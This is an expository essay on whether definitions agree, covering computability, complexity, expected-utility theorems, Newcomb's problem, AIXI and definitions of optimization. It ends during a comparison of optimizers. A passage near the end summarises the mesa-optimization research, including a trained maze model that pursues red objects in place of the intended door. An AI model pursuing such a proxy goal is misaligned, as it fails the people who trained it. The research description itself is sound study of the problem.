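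as far as xⁿ/n!. Suppose that x is 1 and n is 4, so the answer must be within 1/16 of e. The program asks for x to within 1/256 and might receive 0.998. The five terms add up to about 2.703, while e is about 2.718, so the error is well within the limit.

No program can compute the step function this way. Suppose a program for it runs on x = 0 and receives 0 in reply to every request. It must stop after finitely many requests and output something close to 1. Let 2⁻ᵐ be the finest precision it requested. If the program instead runs on x = −2⁻⁽ᵐ⁺¹⁾, 0 is still an accurate enough reply to every request, so it again outputs something close to 1, but the correct answer is 0. In general, every function that a program can compute from approximations is continuous.

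| | Exact real numbers | Approximations |
|---|---|---|
| Step function | computable | not computable |
| Exponential function | not computable | computable |

Braverman and Cook prefer approximations because computers can store only finitely many digits. They point out that a machine that computes with exact real numbers cannot decide which points lie on the graph of eˣ, although any computer can draw that graph. The computer scientist Joseph Traub instead recommends the exact model to physicists as "more appropriate and useful for scientific computation", in a passage that *Numerical Algorithmic Science and Engineering within Computer Science* (2019) quotes.

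The exact model does raise questions that approximation hides. One concerns linear programming, the problem of finding the best value of a quantity subject to linear inequalities. Ordinary computers can solve it quickly, but nobody knows of a method whose number of exact operations stays small however many digits the data have. Braverman and Cook still have the better case about what real computers can do, since a theory in which eˣ is uncomputable is a poor guide to the limits of computers.

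The definitions agree again once we fix how the input is given. If the numbers are only 0 and 1, the machine of Blum, Shub and Smale is equivalent to an ordinary computer. Within the theory of approximation, Braverman and Cook prove that three definitions of a computable bounded set are equivalent. The first requires a program that can draw the set at any resolution, the second a program that approximates the whole set as closely as we like, and the third a program that computes the distance from any point to the set.

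The two theories can also be reconciled by changing one of them. Braverman (2005), in *On the Complexity of Real Functions*, proposes three modifications of the exact machine that make the same sets computable as in the approximation theory. These modifications help translate results, but they aren't independent evidence for either theory, for the same reason that Bernstein and Vazirani's revised quantum machine wasn't independent evidence for Turing's class.

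### Functions that take functions as inputs

Some calculations take a whole function as input, such as the operation that takes a function f on the natural numbers and returns f(0) + f(1). Logicians say that such operations have higher type, and the type rises again when the inputs are operations on functions.

An input of this kind contains infinitely many values, so we again have to decide how to supply it. The computer scientist John Longley, in *Realizability*, lists some of the choices. The input functions might be computable or arbitrary, and they might have a value for every argument or only for some. The calculator might be given the program for f, or might only be able to look up its values one at a time.

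Kleene discovered a tree that shows these choices matter. It consists of finite strings of 0s and 1s, and a machine can check whether any given string belongs to it. Some infinite sequences have all their beginnings in the tree, but none of these sequences is computable. Define F(f) as the length of the shortest beginning of the list f(0), f(1), f(2), … that is not in the tree. If inputs must be computable, F has a value for every input, and a machine can find it by searching, but if arbitrary functions are allowed, the search never ends for some of them and F has no value there.

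*On the Semantics of Intensionality and Intensional Recursion* (2017) calls the result a "Church-Turing anti-thesis" because some of the notions are strongly incompatible. But there are far fewer notions than the number of possible choices suggests. Longley (2018) reports in *Robust computability notions for higher types arising in classical analysis* that a wide range of models and programming languages lead to only a handful of classes of operations that always give a value. The three he names differ in whether the operations have to be computable and whether the inputs do. In the table below, "continuous" means that each answer depends on only finitely much of the input, and h is a function on the natural numbers that no machine can compute.

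| Operation on f | Continuous operations, continuous inputs | Computable operations, continuous inputs | Computable operations, computable inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| f(0) + f(1) | yes | yes | yes |
| h(f(0)) | yes | no | no |
| F(f), from Kleene's tree | no | no | yes |

Longley summed up the subject in three slogans in *Robust computability notions for types arising in classical analysis* (2017). Roughly, they are that all reasonable definitions of computability are equivalent, that they are not equivalent once we admit more complex data, and that under mild conditions they are equivalent after all. The third is true only once we have specified the inputs and the operations allowed on them. This agreement is weaker than that of the 1930s, but it still shows that most of the remaining details of a programming language make no difference to what is computable.

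### Fast computation

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of steps it takes on an input of n symbols never exceeds some fixed polynomial in n, such as n³. For an input of 100 symbols, n³ is a million, while 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰.

Different machines can take very different numbers of steps to do the same job. To test whether a string of length n reads the same backwards, a machine with two tapes can copy the string and compare the two copies from opposite ends, which takes a few times n steps. A machine with one tape has to move back and forth between the two ends, which takes on the order of n² steps whatever program it runs.

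A one-tape machine can imitate any two-tape machine, but the number of steps is roughly squared. If the original takes n³ steps, the imitation takes about n⁶, which is still polynomial. Similar simulations connect Turing machines with the usual models of electronic computers. All these machines therefore solve the same problems in polynomial time. This agreement depends on measuring speed coarsely, since a particular problem may take n steps on one machine and n² on another.

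The agreement also depends on what we count as one step. If a machine could multiply numbers of any size in a single step, it could start with 2 and square it repeatedly, 30 times, in 30 steps. The result has more than a billion binary digits, so a Turing machine would need more than a billion steps just to write it down. The agreement covers only machines whose steps involve a realistic amount of work.

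The extended Church–Turing thesis is a bolder claim about all physical machines. In Braverman and Cook's formulation, if any physical system computes a function in time T(n), a Turing machine computes it in time T(n)ᶜ for some constant c. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor gave strong grounds for doubting this when he found an algorithm that a quantum computer could use to factor a whole number in time polynomial in the number of its digits.

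Shor's algorithm turns factoring into a search for a repeating pattern. To factor 15, we take the powers of 7 and divide each by 15. The remainders are 7, 4, 13, 1, and then they repeat, so the pattern has length 4. Since 7⁴ leaves a remainder of 1, 7⁴ − 1 is a multiple of 15. It equals (7² − 1)(7² + 1), or 48 × 50. The greatest common divisor of 48 and 15 is 3, and that of 50 and 15 is 5, which gives us both factors. Some starting numbers don't work, and then we try another. When the number to be factored is large, an ordinary computer can do every step quickly except finding the length of the pattern. A quantum computer finds it by putting many powers into a single quantum state and making the contributions of wrong lengths largely cancel.

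This would refute the extended thesis if people can build quantum computers large enough to run the algorithm on long numbers, and if no polynomial-time factoring algorithm exists for ordinary computers. Most computer scientists believe the second condition holds, but nobody has proved it. The original Church–Turing thesis is unaffected either way, since quantum computers compute no new functions.

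The ordinary models agreed on which problems can be solved in polynomial time because each could simulate the others with at most a polynomial slowdown, but none of them used quantum effects. Their agreement was therefore good evidence about the machines people had thought of, but much weaker evidence about all the machines that physics allows.

### What Herbrand's wording allows

So far the disagreements have mostly come from new kinds of input or new demands on speed. Definitions can also disagree about which functions of whole numbers are computable when they idealize the calculator differently. For example, Herbrand's version of recursiveness requires only that the equations have a unique solution, so it admits all the hyperarithmetical functions.

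We can see how uniqueness lets in a function that no machine computes. Let E(x, s) be 1 if Turing machine number x, started on a blank tape, stops at step s, and 0 otherwise. A clerk can calculate E by following the machine for s steps. Now look for a function g that meets two conditions for every x:

- if g(x) is not 0, then E(x, g(x)) = 1;
- if g(x) is 0, then E(x, y) = 0 for every y.

We can write both conditions as equations. If we count steps from 1, their only solution is the function g, where g(x) is the step at which machine x stops, or 0 if the machine runs forever. Herbrand's wording therefore accepts g, although a machine that computed g could decide which machines stop. Gödel's rules for deriving values never produce g(x) = 0 for a machine that runs forever, because that would require checking infinitely many values of y.

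The hyperarithmetical functions go much further than g. Suppose we have a complete list of the Turing machines that stop. We can then make a second list, of the machines that stop when they are allowed to consult the first, and so on. We can continue past all the finite stages, as long as a machine can keep track of the order of the stages. The hyperarithmetical functions are the functions we can compute from one of these lists.

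Kleene proved in 1955 that the same class can also be defined using formulas about all sets of numbers instead of lists built up in stages. So separately framed definitions agree here as well, but no clerk could calculate most of the functions they define.

Carl (2013), in *Towards a Church-Turing-Thesis for Infinitary Computations*, takes this kind of idealization further. He points out that the clerk is already an idealized person, and imagines an even more idealized agent who has unlimited room for writing and can keep working after infinitely many steps. He then defines a formal version of this agent, deliberately making it powerful enough to do anything the imagined agent could. He proves that it still computes exactly what Turing machines with infinitely long tapes and running times compute.

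Carl gives plausible reasons to think the formal agent covers everything the imagined one could do, but he can't prove it, and this is the argument's weak point. If he is right, the clerk and the infinite agent each determine a stable class of computations. Agreement about each class doesn't determine which of the two to study. In the 1930s Hilbert's problem settled that choice.

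## Expected utility and the ideal agent

Decision theory, the study of rational choice, idealizes a person who chooses, much as the clerk idealizes a person who calculates. Under its standard definition, an ideal agent takes the option with the highest expected utility. To find an option's expected utility, we multiply the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and add the results. If a fair coin toss decides between outcomes worth 10 and 2, the expected utility is ½ × 10 + ½ × 2 = 6.

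Expected utility maximization is the strongest candidate for an agreed definition of an agent, because several people derived it from different assumptions. Each derivation is a representation theorem, which shows that if someone's preferences meet certain conditions, we can describe that person as maximizing expected utility. But the theorems take different things as given, and people who accept them still disagree about what an ideal agent would do.

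### Four axioms about lotteries

John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published the best-known theorem in 1944. It concerns lotteries, which give each of several outcomes with a known probability. Write A ≼ B if the agent likes B at least as much as A. The axioms, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* explains, are:

1. Completeness: for any A and B, either A ≼ B or B ≼ A.
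2. Transitivity: if A ≼ B and B ≼ C, then A ≼ C.
3. Continuity: if A ≼ B ≼ C, then some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
4. Independence: if A ≼ B, then a lottery that gives A with probability p and C otherwise is no better than one that gives B with probability p and C otherwise.

The theorem is that preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that, for all lotteries A and B, A ≼ B exactly when A's expected utility is no greater than B's. Any other function that represents the preferences in this way has the form au + b, with a > 0, so utility, like temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit, is fixed except for the choice of zero point and unit.

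The encyclopedia's example is a choice of holidays. Suppose you like Cardiff best and Amsterdam least, and we give them utilities of 1 and 0. If Bangkok is as good to you as a ¾ chance of Cardiff and a ¼ chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok has utility ¾. In a lottery with equal chances of Bangkok and Cardiff, independence allows us to replace Bangkok with the lottery that is just as good. We then have a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam in which the chance of Cardiff is ½ × ¾ + ½ × 1 = ⅞, which is also the expected utility of the original lottery. We can reduce every lottery to a chance of the best outcome in this way, and the agent prefers the lottery with the higher chance.

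Independence is the axiom that people most famously break. The French economist Maurice Allais devised a test in the 1950s, of which this is a version with 100 numbered tickets:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L₁ | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| L₂ | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| L₃ | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| L₄ | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

Many people prefer L₂ to L₁ and L₃ to L₄, but no utility function is consistent with both preferences. The last column is the same within each pair, so the first preference requires 34u(2,400) to be greater than u(0) + 33u(2,500), and the second requires it to be smaller. Yet many of these people see nothing irrational in their choices, even after someone explains the conflict.

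### Savage's acts and Jeffrey's propositions

Von Neumann and Morgenstern took probabilities as given, but a mountaineer deciding whether to climb has to judge the weather for herself. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage derived probabilities and utilities together. He starts with states of the world, such as rain or sun, and outcomes, such as a wet walk. An act assigns an outcome to every state. If you would rather win a prize when it rains than win the same prize when it snows, Savage concludes that you think rain is more likely. He proves that if your preferences among acts satisfy six axioms, exactly one probability function fits those preferences, along with a utility function that is unique up to a change of scale.

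This strong result requires the agent to have preferences about every possible assignment of outcomes to states. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, one of these acts would have to bring total bliss for everyone even in a state where a meteor wipes out the human race. It is hard to see why a rational person needs a preference about such an act.

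The philosopher Richard Jeffrey avoided such acts by using propositions for everything. "It will rain" and "I take my umbrella" both have a probability and a utility. If p can come true in the ways p₁, p₂, and so on, its utility is the average

V(p) = V(p₁)P(p₁ | p) + V(p₂)P(p₂ | p) + …

where P(p₁ | p) is the probability of p₁ given p. The agent can ignore anything she considers impossible. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* favours this approach for an agent who is part of the physical world and has beliefs about herself.

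The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved the representation theorem for Jeffrey's theory, and discusses its uniqueness in *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability* (1967). Preferences that satisfy his axioms have a probability function and a utility function that represent them, but usually many other pairs represent them equally well. To get another pair, set the utility of a certainty at 0, choose a suitable number λ, multiply each probability by 1 + λV, and divide each utility by the same factor. With λ = 1/6, for example:

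| | First probability | First utility | Second probability | Second utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry day | 0.4 | 3 | 0.6 | 2 |
| Wet day | 0.6 | −2 | 0.4 | −3 |
| Either | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The two columns of utilities rank everything in the same order. Probability times utility is also the same in both pairs (1.2 for a dry day and −1.2 for a wet one), so the averages from Jeffrey's formula keep their order too. But rain is more likely than not only in the first pair, and we can't tell from any of the agent's preferences between propositions which pair describes the agent's beliefs.

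| Theorem | What it takes as given | What it fixes |
|---|---|---|
| von Neumann–Morgenstern | known probabilities, preferences among lotteries | utility, up to scale |
| Savage | states, outcomes, preferences among all acts | one probability function; utility, up to scale |
| Jeffrey–Bolker | preferences among propositions | probability and utility only as a pair, with many pairs possible unless utilities are unbounded |

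The philosopher James Joyce showed how to repair the last result by also taking as given which propositions the agent considers more likely than others.

The three theorems support one another less than the definitions of the 1930s did. Savage's proof uses von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem for its final step. Jeffrey admitted that one of his axioms "is there because we need it", so he chose it knowing the result he wanted.

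A representation theorem also doesn't prove that the agent really has the beliefs and utilities it yields. We could instead say that her degrees of belief are the squares of those probabilities, which breaks the laws of probability, and that she weights each utility by the square root of her degree of belief. This description predicts the same choices. Someone who prefers the usual description can point out that it is simpler, but the theorem itself gives no reason to prefer either.

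### Newcomb's problem

In Newcomb's problem, named after the physicist William Newcomb, a predictor who is right 99% of the time has prepared two boxes. The open box contains $1,000. The closed box contains $1,000,000 if the predictor expected you to take only that box, and nothing if the predictor expected you to take both. The predictor has left. Should you take only the closed box, or both? Two theories of how to maximize expected utility give opposite answers.

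Evidential decision theory follows Jeffrey's formula and treats your choice as evidence about what is in the closed box. If each dollar is worth one unit of utility, the values are:

- one box: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000;
- both boxes: 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001,000 = 11,000.

In causal decision theory, a choice is judged only by its effects, and your choice can't change what is already in the closed box. If q is the probability that the closed box is full, the expected value of taking only that box is $1,000,000q, and that of taking both is $1,000,000q + $1,000. Taking both is better by $1,000 whatever q is.

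Defenders of evidential theory point out that people who take one box usually leave as millionaires, while people who take both usually leave with only $1,000. Defenders of causal theory reply that each of those millionaires would have had $1,000 more by taking both. The two theories disagree whenever the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05%, because evidential theory then favours taking one box.

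Savage's framework gives different answers depending on how we describe the states. If they are "the box is full" and "the box is empty", taking both boxes is better in each state. If they are "the predictor is right" and "the predictor is wrong", with probabilities of 99% and 1%, the expected value is again 990,000 for taking one box and 11,000 for taking both. Savage's axioms make sense only if the states are independent of the acts, but independence can be causal or probabilistic. Whether the box is full is causally independent of your choice, though your choice is evidence about it. Whether the predictor is right is only probabilistically independent of your choice, because the prediction is already made and your choice determines whether it is correct.

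According to *Coherent Care*, the two theories differ in that evidential theory needs only probabilities and utilities, while causal theory also needs information about what would happen if the agent acted differently. Joyce (1999) saw the lack of an adequate representation theorem as causal theory's main weakness, since evidential theory had Bolker's. He proved a similar theorem for causal theory. Because both theories now have one, having a representation theorem is no longer a reason to prefer either.

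The two theories still agree whenever an act gives no evidence about things it doesn't cause, which covers most everyday choices. They disagree about Newcomb's problem, but it can't serve as a test the way Ackermann's function did for the primitive recursive functions, because people disagree about the right answer.

### Incomplete preferences and markets

Many philosophers deny that rationality requires completeness. Suppose someone has to choose between working as a dancer and working as a doctor in a remote region. She values both self-expression and service, but has no view about how much of one is worth how much of the other. Instead of a single utility function, we can describe her with a set of them, in this case two:

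| | Function that favours self-expression | Function that favours service |
|---|---|---|
| Dancer | 10 | 3 |
| Dancer with a pay rise | 11 | 4 |
| Doctor | 4 | 9 |

She prefers one option to another only if every function in the set ranks it higher. So she prefers dancing with the pay rise to dancing without it, but has no preference between either of these and being a doctor. She isn't indifferent between dancing and medicine, because if she were, she would prefer dancing with the pay rise to medicine.

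Some economists avoid the problem of incomplete preferences by equating preference with choice. A person deciding between two careers has to choose something, so her preferences are automatically complete. But then they no longer show whether she judges one career better than the other. Jeffrey's compromise was to allow gaps in a person's preferences as long as she could fill them without breaking the other axioms.

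A common argument for expected utility is that people who break its axioms can be exploited by a "money pump". Someone who prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C will pay a small fee for each swap and end up where she started, but poorer. In AXRP's *15 - Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, a podcast interview, the researcher John Wentworth gives financial markets as a counterexample to the idea that anything immune to money pumps must maximize a utility function. Nobody can extract free money from an ideal market, yet the market need not behave like a single expected utility maximizer.

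For example, suppose Ann and Bob own 100 apples and 100 loaves between them. Ann always keeps three quarters of her wealth in apples and the rest in bread, while Bob always keeps a quarter of his in apples and the rest in bread. If Ann has five sixths of the wealth, an apple trades for two loaves. At that price everything they own is worth 300 loaves, of which Ann has 250 and Bob 50. Ann wants apples worth 187.5 loaves and Bob wants apples worth 12.5. These add up to 200 loaves, which is the value of the 100 apples. If Bob has five sixths of the wealth instead, an apple trades for half a loaf.

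Now an outsider offers one apple for one loaf. The traders accept in the first case and refuse in the second, although their total holdings are the same, so no utility function that depends only on the totals can predict what they do. Wentworth explains that the prices a market accepts can depend on the path it took to its present holdings, since different earlier trades may have enriched people with different tastes. Yet the outsider can't take goods out of this market for nothing, because once Ann and Bob have finished trading, any such loss would leave at least one of them worse off, and that person would refuse.

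Letting the utility function depend on who owns what doesn't solve the problem, because if a change helps Ann and hurts Bob, Bob will refuse it and Ann will refuse the reverse. The market is therefore like the woman choosing a career, with one utility function for each trader. Traders who can compensate each other may be able to settle such cases and act more like a single agent, but they have to agree on fair compensation, which their utility functions alone don't determine.

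### When every policy maximizes something

If utilities can depend on whole histories, any policy maximizes expected utility for some utility function. For any policy, we can assign utility 1 to every history in which all the actions are the ones the policy prescribes, and utility 0 to every other history. The policy then maximizes expected utility. A chess player who always resigns on the first move maximizes such a function, and so does a stone, if we count lying still as an action. The triviality objection is that defining agents as expected utility maximizers therefore fails to distinguish them from anything else.

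The same method can reconcile people's apparent violations with the axioms. If the $0 in L₁ counts as "nothing, when I could have had $2,400 for certain", it is a different outcome from an ordinary $0, and Allais's subjects satisfy independence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one response is to limit which differences between outcomes an agent may reasonably care about. Another is to accept that the theory excludes nothing and use it to organize what we know about someone's beliefs and desires. The second response is reasonable for describing people, but it gives up on a definition that separates agents from stones.

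Restricting the utility functions does make the definition exclude some things. For example, a robot in a circle of three rooms can either stay where it is or move to the next room at each step. A policy specifies which it does in each room, so there are 2³ = 8 policies.

- If utility can depend on the whole history, all eight policies are optimal for some utility function that ranks them above every other policy.
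- Suppose instead that each room has a fixed reward, which the robot collects for every step it spends there, and that the rooms don't all have the same reward. If later rewards count for a little less, only six policies can be optimal. Always moving is worse than stopping in the best room, and always staying is a mistake in any room that comes just before a better one.
- If only one room has a reward, just three policies remain. Each consists of moving until the robot reaches that room and then staying there.

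Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, applied the idea to 10,000 randomly generated environments. They gave rewards to some of the possible moves in each environment, computed optimal policies for half of the environments, and chose policies at random for the rest. A simple classifier could then use features of a policy to help tell whether it had been computed as optimal or chosen at random. The most useful feature was whether the policy stayed in the same state. The experiment supports the claim that restricted rewards have a detectable effect on behaviour, though only in environments with ten states.

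The reply therefore works, but we still have to decide which restriction to use. If we reward the robot for moving rather than for being in a room, always moving is optimal again. We could allow only simple utility functions, but then we would need a measure of simplicity.

### AIXI and the choice of universal machine

One such measure is K, the length in bits of the shortest program, which also appears in the definition of random sequences. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter used it to supply an ideal agent's beliefs. He called the agent AIXI, and it is the most ambitious attempt to define ideal agency in full. At each step an agent acts and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. An environment, ν, gives the probability of each observation and reward after any history. Let V(π, ν) be the average reward that policy π can expect in ν, with weights that make distant rewards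 count for less. In the version that Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, study, the Legg–Hutter intelligence of π is

Υ(π) = the sum over all environments ν of 2^(−K(ν)) × V(π, ν).

The sum covers every environment whose probabilities a program can approximate from below. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of about one thousandth, and one with a 20-bit program about one millionth. In 2007, Shane Legg and Hutter proposed the sum as a measure of the ability to achieve goals in many different environments. AIXI is a policy with the highest possible score. No machine can compute it, but a computable policy can come as close to its score as we like by storing AIXI's actions for enough steps in a table.

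Program length depends on which universal machine runs the programs, but the choice of machine matters little for measuring the complexity of strings. If one machine can simulate another after reading 10 extra bits, no string's complexity on the first is more than 10 bits higher than on the second. Theorems of this kind are called invariance theorems. Leike and Hutter show that no similar theorem holds for Legg–Hutter intelligence or AIXI.

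Suppose a policy has the highest score on one universal machine, and its first action is a. We can choose another universal machine that gives nearly all the weight to an environment where a leads to a reward of 0 forever and every other first action leads to a reward of 1 forever. On that machine, the original policy scores close to 0, while every policy that begins with a different action scores close to 1.

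AIXI's behaviour can change just as much. Leike and Hutter's construction works for any computable policy, including one that always does nothing:

1. Define an environment that behaves exactly as AIXI originally expected for as long as the agent does nothing. If the agent ever does anything else, its reward is 0 forever.
2. Choose a machine that gives this environment a weight of ½ and the original mixture of environments a total weight of 0.05.
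3. The threatening environment then has 10/11 of the total weight. Any action other than doing nothing has an expected value of at most 1/11, or about 0.09.
4. As long as doing nothing promises more than 0.1, AIXI does nothing.

Experience can't correct the mistake. While AIXI does nothing, the threatening environment makes the same predictions as the original mixture, so no observation counts against it. Programs that only predict a sequence don't have this problem, because they see the next symbol whether or not they expected it, whereas an agent learns what an action does only by trying it. The total number of errors these programs make on any computable sequence is limited on every universal machine, although the limit depends on the machine. For AIXI, according to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), "there can be no invariance theorem".

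AIXI can also be defended as Pareto optimal, but Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in some. No policy fails this test, because whenever two policies choose different actions, some environment rewards the first and punishes the second. Expected utility maximization likewise excludes no policy when utilities can be assigned to whole histories.

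The choice of universal Turing machine does not affect which functions are computable, because any universal machine can imitate any other, though it may affect the length of a function's program. Changing the machine also leaves the class of environments in the Legg–Hutter sum unchanged. But it changes the weights of those environments, and two machines can weight them so differently that the resulting scores rank policies in opposite orders.

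A natural choice of machine would solve the problem if there were one. Markus Müller looked for one by considering how easily universal machines imitate each other. He hoped the resulting probabilities would settle into a stable distribution over machines, but no such distribution exists. We could instead accept only machines that can imitate a reference machine, and be imitated by it, using short programs, but then we have to choose the reference machine.

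Making the agent explore more reduces its dependence on the choice of universal machine. Tor Lattimore's BayesExp adds exploration to AIXI, and in every computable environment its average shortfall from the best achievable value shrinks to zero, whichever machine we choose. But this shortfall is relative only to what the agent can still achieve from its current position. An agent that enters an inescapable trap, where every action gives a low reward, can therefore have no shortfall at all. BayesExp also has to try actions that it already rates as very likely to be disastrous.

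## Definitions of optimization

If a utility function can reward anything, a stone that lies still maximizes one. A definition of optimization can exclude the stone if it depends not only on a system's choices but also on how unlikely its results are, whether it recovers from interference, or how it works inside. According to *Defining optimization*, a wiki page on agent foundations, researchers have not yet accepted any formal definition, though people tend to think they know optimization when they see it. Four proposals differ in what they measure, and only some are mathematically related.

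### Counting bits

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) proposes a measure of how far a result beats chance. We need a ranking of the possible outcomes and a probability for each outcome in the absence of any optimization. If the actual outcome is x, the optimization power in bits is

log₂(1 / chance of an outcome ranked at least as high as x).

Suppose there are 1,024 equally likely states and the result is the fourth best. Four states rank at least as high, counting the result itself, so the chance that a random state would do as well is 4/1,024 = 1/256. Since 2⁸ = 256, the result scores 8 bits. The best state would score 10 bits.

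The score depends only on the result, not on the effort behind it. A blind search that tries 256 of the states and keeps the best has about a 68% chance of scoring 8 bits or more. When a reader raised a similar point, Yudkowsky replied that he did not mean to measure how hard the search was.

For Yudkowsky, an optimizer needs more than a high score. Mentioning its preferences and power must also shorten our description of what will happen, and there must be no better description that leaves them out. If we know a coin always lands heads, we gain nothing by adding that it wants to. We can't predict a strong chess player's moves, but knowing that she is trying to win lets us predict that she will beat a beginner. Whether something counts as an optimizer depends on the observer, because someone who could model every cell in the player's brain would not need to mention her aims.

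Another reader objected to using the bits as evidence of an optimizer. Suppose we know that any optimizer in the area would achieve at least 100 bits. A 10-bit result is then evidence against an optimizer, even though chance would produce a result that good only once in 1,024 tries. The objection is correct, so we need to know what an optimizer would probably have achieved as well as what chance would.

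### Returning to a target

Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) defines an optimizing system by how it changes over time. Such a system tends to move from any configuration in a large set, the basin of attraction, to a much smaller set of target configurations, even if something disturbs it on the way.

One of his examples is a program that finds the square root of 2 by making (x² − 2)² as small as possible. At each step it subtracts 0.001 times the slope, which is 4x(x² − 2). If x starts at 1, the slope is −4, so the next estimate is 1.004. If someone changes the estimate to 3 while the program is running, the estimate will still end up at √2. Most programs would give a wrong answer or crash after such interference.

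Flint's claim that the first estimate can be any number isn't quite right. From −1 the program settles on −√2, and from 100 it jumps to about −3,899 and then to numbers ever further from zero. His definition allows for this, since he says every basin has an edge.

Billiard balls moving around a table are not an optimizing system. They eventually stop, but if we move one of them before then, they stop somewhere else.

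Flint applies his definition to whole systems and doesn't require one part to control the rest. A tree grows towards its full size, and can regrow from a cut trunk, but it doesn't divide into a part that optimizes and a part that is optimized. Flint uses this idea to answer Daniel Filan, who asks in *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* whether a person's liver is optimizing her income, since she can't earn money without it. Flint compares this to asking whether the planet or the star is doing the orbiting. His answer avoids calling the liver an optimizer, but it also means that we can't ask whether a chess program is an optimizer until we add a board and an opponent.

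### Shortening a description

The third definition comes from information theory, the mathematics of storing and sending messages. A good code gives short strings to common messages, as Morse code does with a single dot for "e". If a model M gives a state the probability p, the best code for M uses log₂(1/p) bits for that state. In *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (2021), John Wentworth defines optimizing as changing the world so that its state takes fewer bits on average to describe in the same code.

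He shows that this is equivalent to maximizing expected utility. To turn a utility function u into a model, give each outcome x a weight of 2 to the power u(x), and divide by the total so that the probabilities add up to 1. With utilities of 2, 1 and 0, the weights are 4, 2 and 1, and their total is 7:

| Outcome | Utility | Probability in the model | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 2 | 4/7 | 0.81 |
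| Fair | 1 | 2/7 | 1.81 |
| Bad | 0 | 1/7 | 2.81 |

In every row, utility and bits add up to 2.81, so each extra unit of utility saves one bit. Suppose one action always leads to the fair outcome, while another leads to the good one with probability 0.6 and the bad one with probability 0.4. The first has an expected utility of 1 and takes 1.81 bits. The second is better by both measures, with an expected utility of 1.2 and an average of 1.61 bits. The first action has the more predictable result, but the code lengths depend on what the agent wants, not on what is likely to happen.

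We can also go from a model to a utility function by setting the utility of each outcome to the logarithm of its probability. The equivalence holds whenever the weights have a finite total, as they always do if there are finitely many outcomes. It can fail otherwise, because infinitely many outcomes with the same utility can't all have the same positive probability.

The two definitions are equivalent, but since one is a rewording of the other, their agreement is not evidence for either. The triviality objection also applies to the description-length version, since we can choose a model that gives a high probability to whatever a stone does.

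### Searching inside

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer by its internal workings. The system must search through a set of possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score high on an objective, and it must represent that objective explicitly. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimizer under this definition because its designer did the searching.

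In machine learning, a training procedure adjusts a model until its outputs score well. Suppose we train a model to reach the door in a series of mazes, and every door happens to be red. The model might learn to aim for doors or to aim for red things, and its behaviour in training would be the same either way. If we then put it in a maze with a blue door and some red furniture, a model that had learned to aim for red things would go to the furniture instead of the door.

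In a 2021 interview on AXRP, Evan Hubinger argued that we also can't tell from a model's behaviour in training whether it searches or follows a collection of rules of thumb, though the two kinds of model may behave very differently in new situations. He said we need to know what an optimizer looks like inside, for instance how simple it is, to predict which kind training will produce. Filan shares the view that agency is a mechanical fact about how a system works.

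The definition is hard to apply, partly because people can see little of what happens inside a neural network. Hubinger and colleagues admit that "optimizer" has no general and precise definition and that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for pursuing a coherent goal.

### Five systems compared

To compare the definitions, we have to supply what each one needs. Let the ranking favour low positions for a ball in a bowl, temperatures near 20°C for a thermostat, water inside the bottle for a bottle cap, and wins for a chess program. Let the model in Wentworth's definition give these outcomes a high probability. The chess program looks ahead through possible moves and plays against a weaker opponent. The last system is a table that lists the program's move for every possible position. (No computer could store such a table, but we can still ask how each definition would classify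 it.)

A dagger marks a verdict that the definition's author gives for the same or a very similar system. The other verdicts follow from applying the definitions.

| System | Yudkowsky | Flint | Wentworth | Hubinger and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball settling in a bowl | no, though it scores bits | yes† | yes | no |
| Thermostat and its room | depends on the observer | yes | yes | no |
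| Bottle cap | no, though it scores bits | no† | no | no† |
| Chess program | yes† | yes | yes | yes† |
| Table of the program's moves | yes | yes | yes | no† |

The definitions disagree about the ball. It rolls to the bottom from anywhere in the bowl, even if we nudge it, and Flint's definition requires only such dynamics. It also scores bits of optimization for ending up so low, but gravity and friction already explain where it goes, so by Yudkowsky's second condition we have no reason to call it an optimizer. *Defining optimization* accepts that such systems are optimizers, but is more interested in the ones we call agents. Including them seems reasonable in a definition of optimization, but would make a definition of agency too broad.

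Suppose the thermostat is set to 20°C and that, without heating or cooling, every temperature from 4°C to 36°C would be equally likely. A room at 19°C then scores 4 bits, because only 2 degrees of that 32-degree range are at least as close to 20°C. An electrician who knows the wiring can predict each click of the switch without mentioning a goal. For someone who has never seen a thermostat, the best description available may be that it keeps the room near 20°C. The other definitions don't depend on what the observer knows. The room returns to its target temperature after someone opens a window, and the thermostat follows a fixed rule without searching.

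The bottle cap shows why bits alone are a poor test of optimization. If a one-litre bottle sits in a cupboard of 1,024 litres, and every arrangement of the water molecules is equally likely, the cap scores 10 bits for each molecule. Even with only a drop of water in the bottle, it would score far more than the 20 or so bits a chess program scores by winning a game that random moves would win once in a million tries. The cap fails Yudkowsky's other conditions because "a rigid lid" describes it better. It fails Flint's definition because the water starts inside the bottle and stays there, and spilled water doesn't go back in. Because spilled water doesn't go back in, the cap also never shortens the description of that water in Wentworth's sense.

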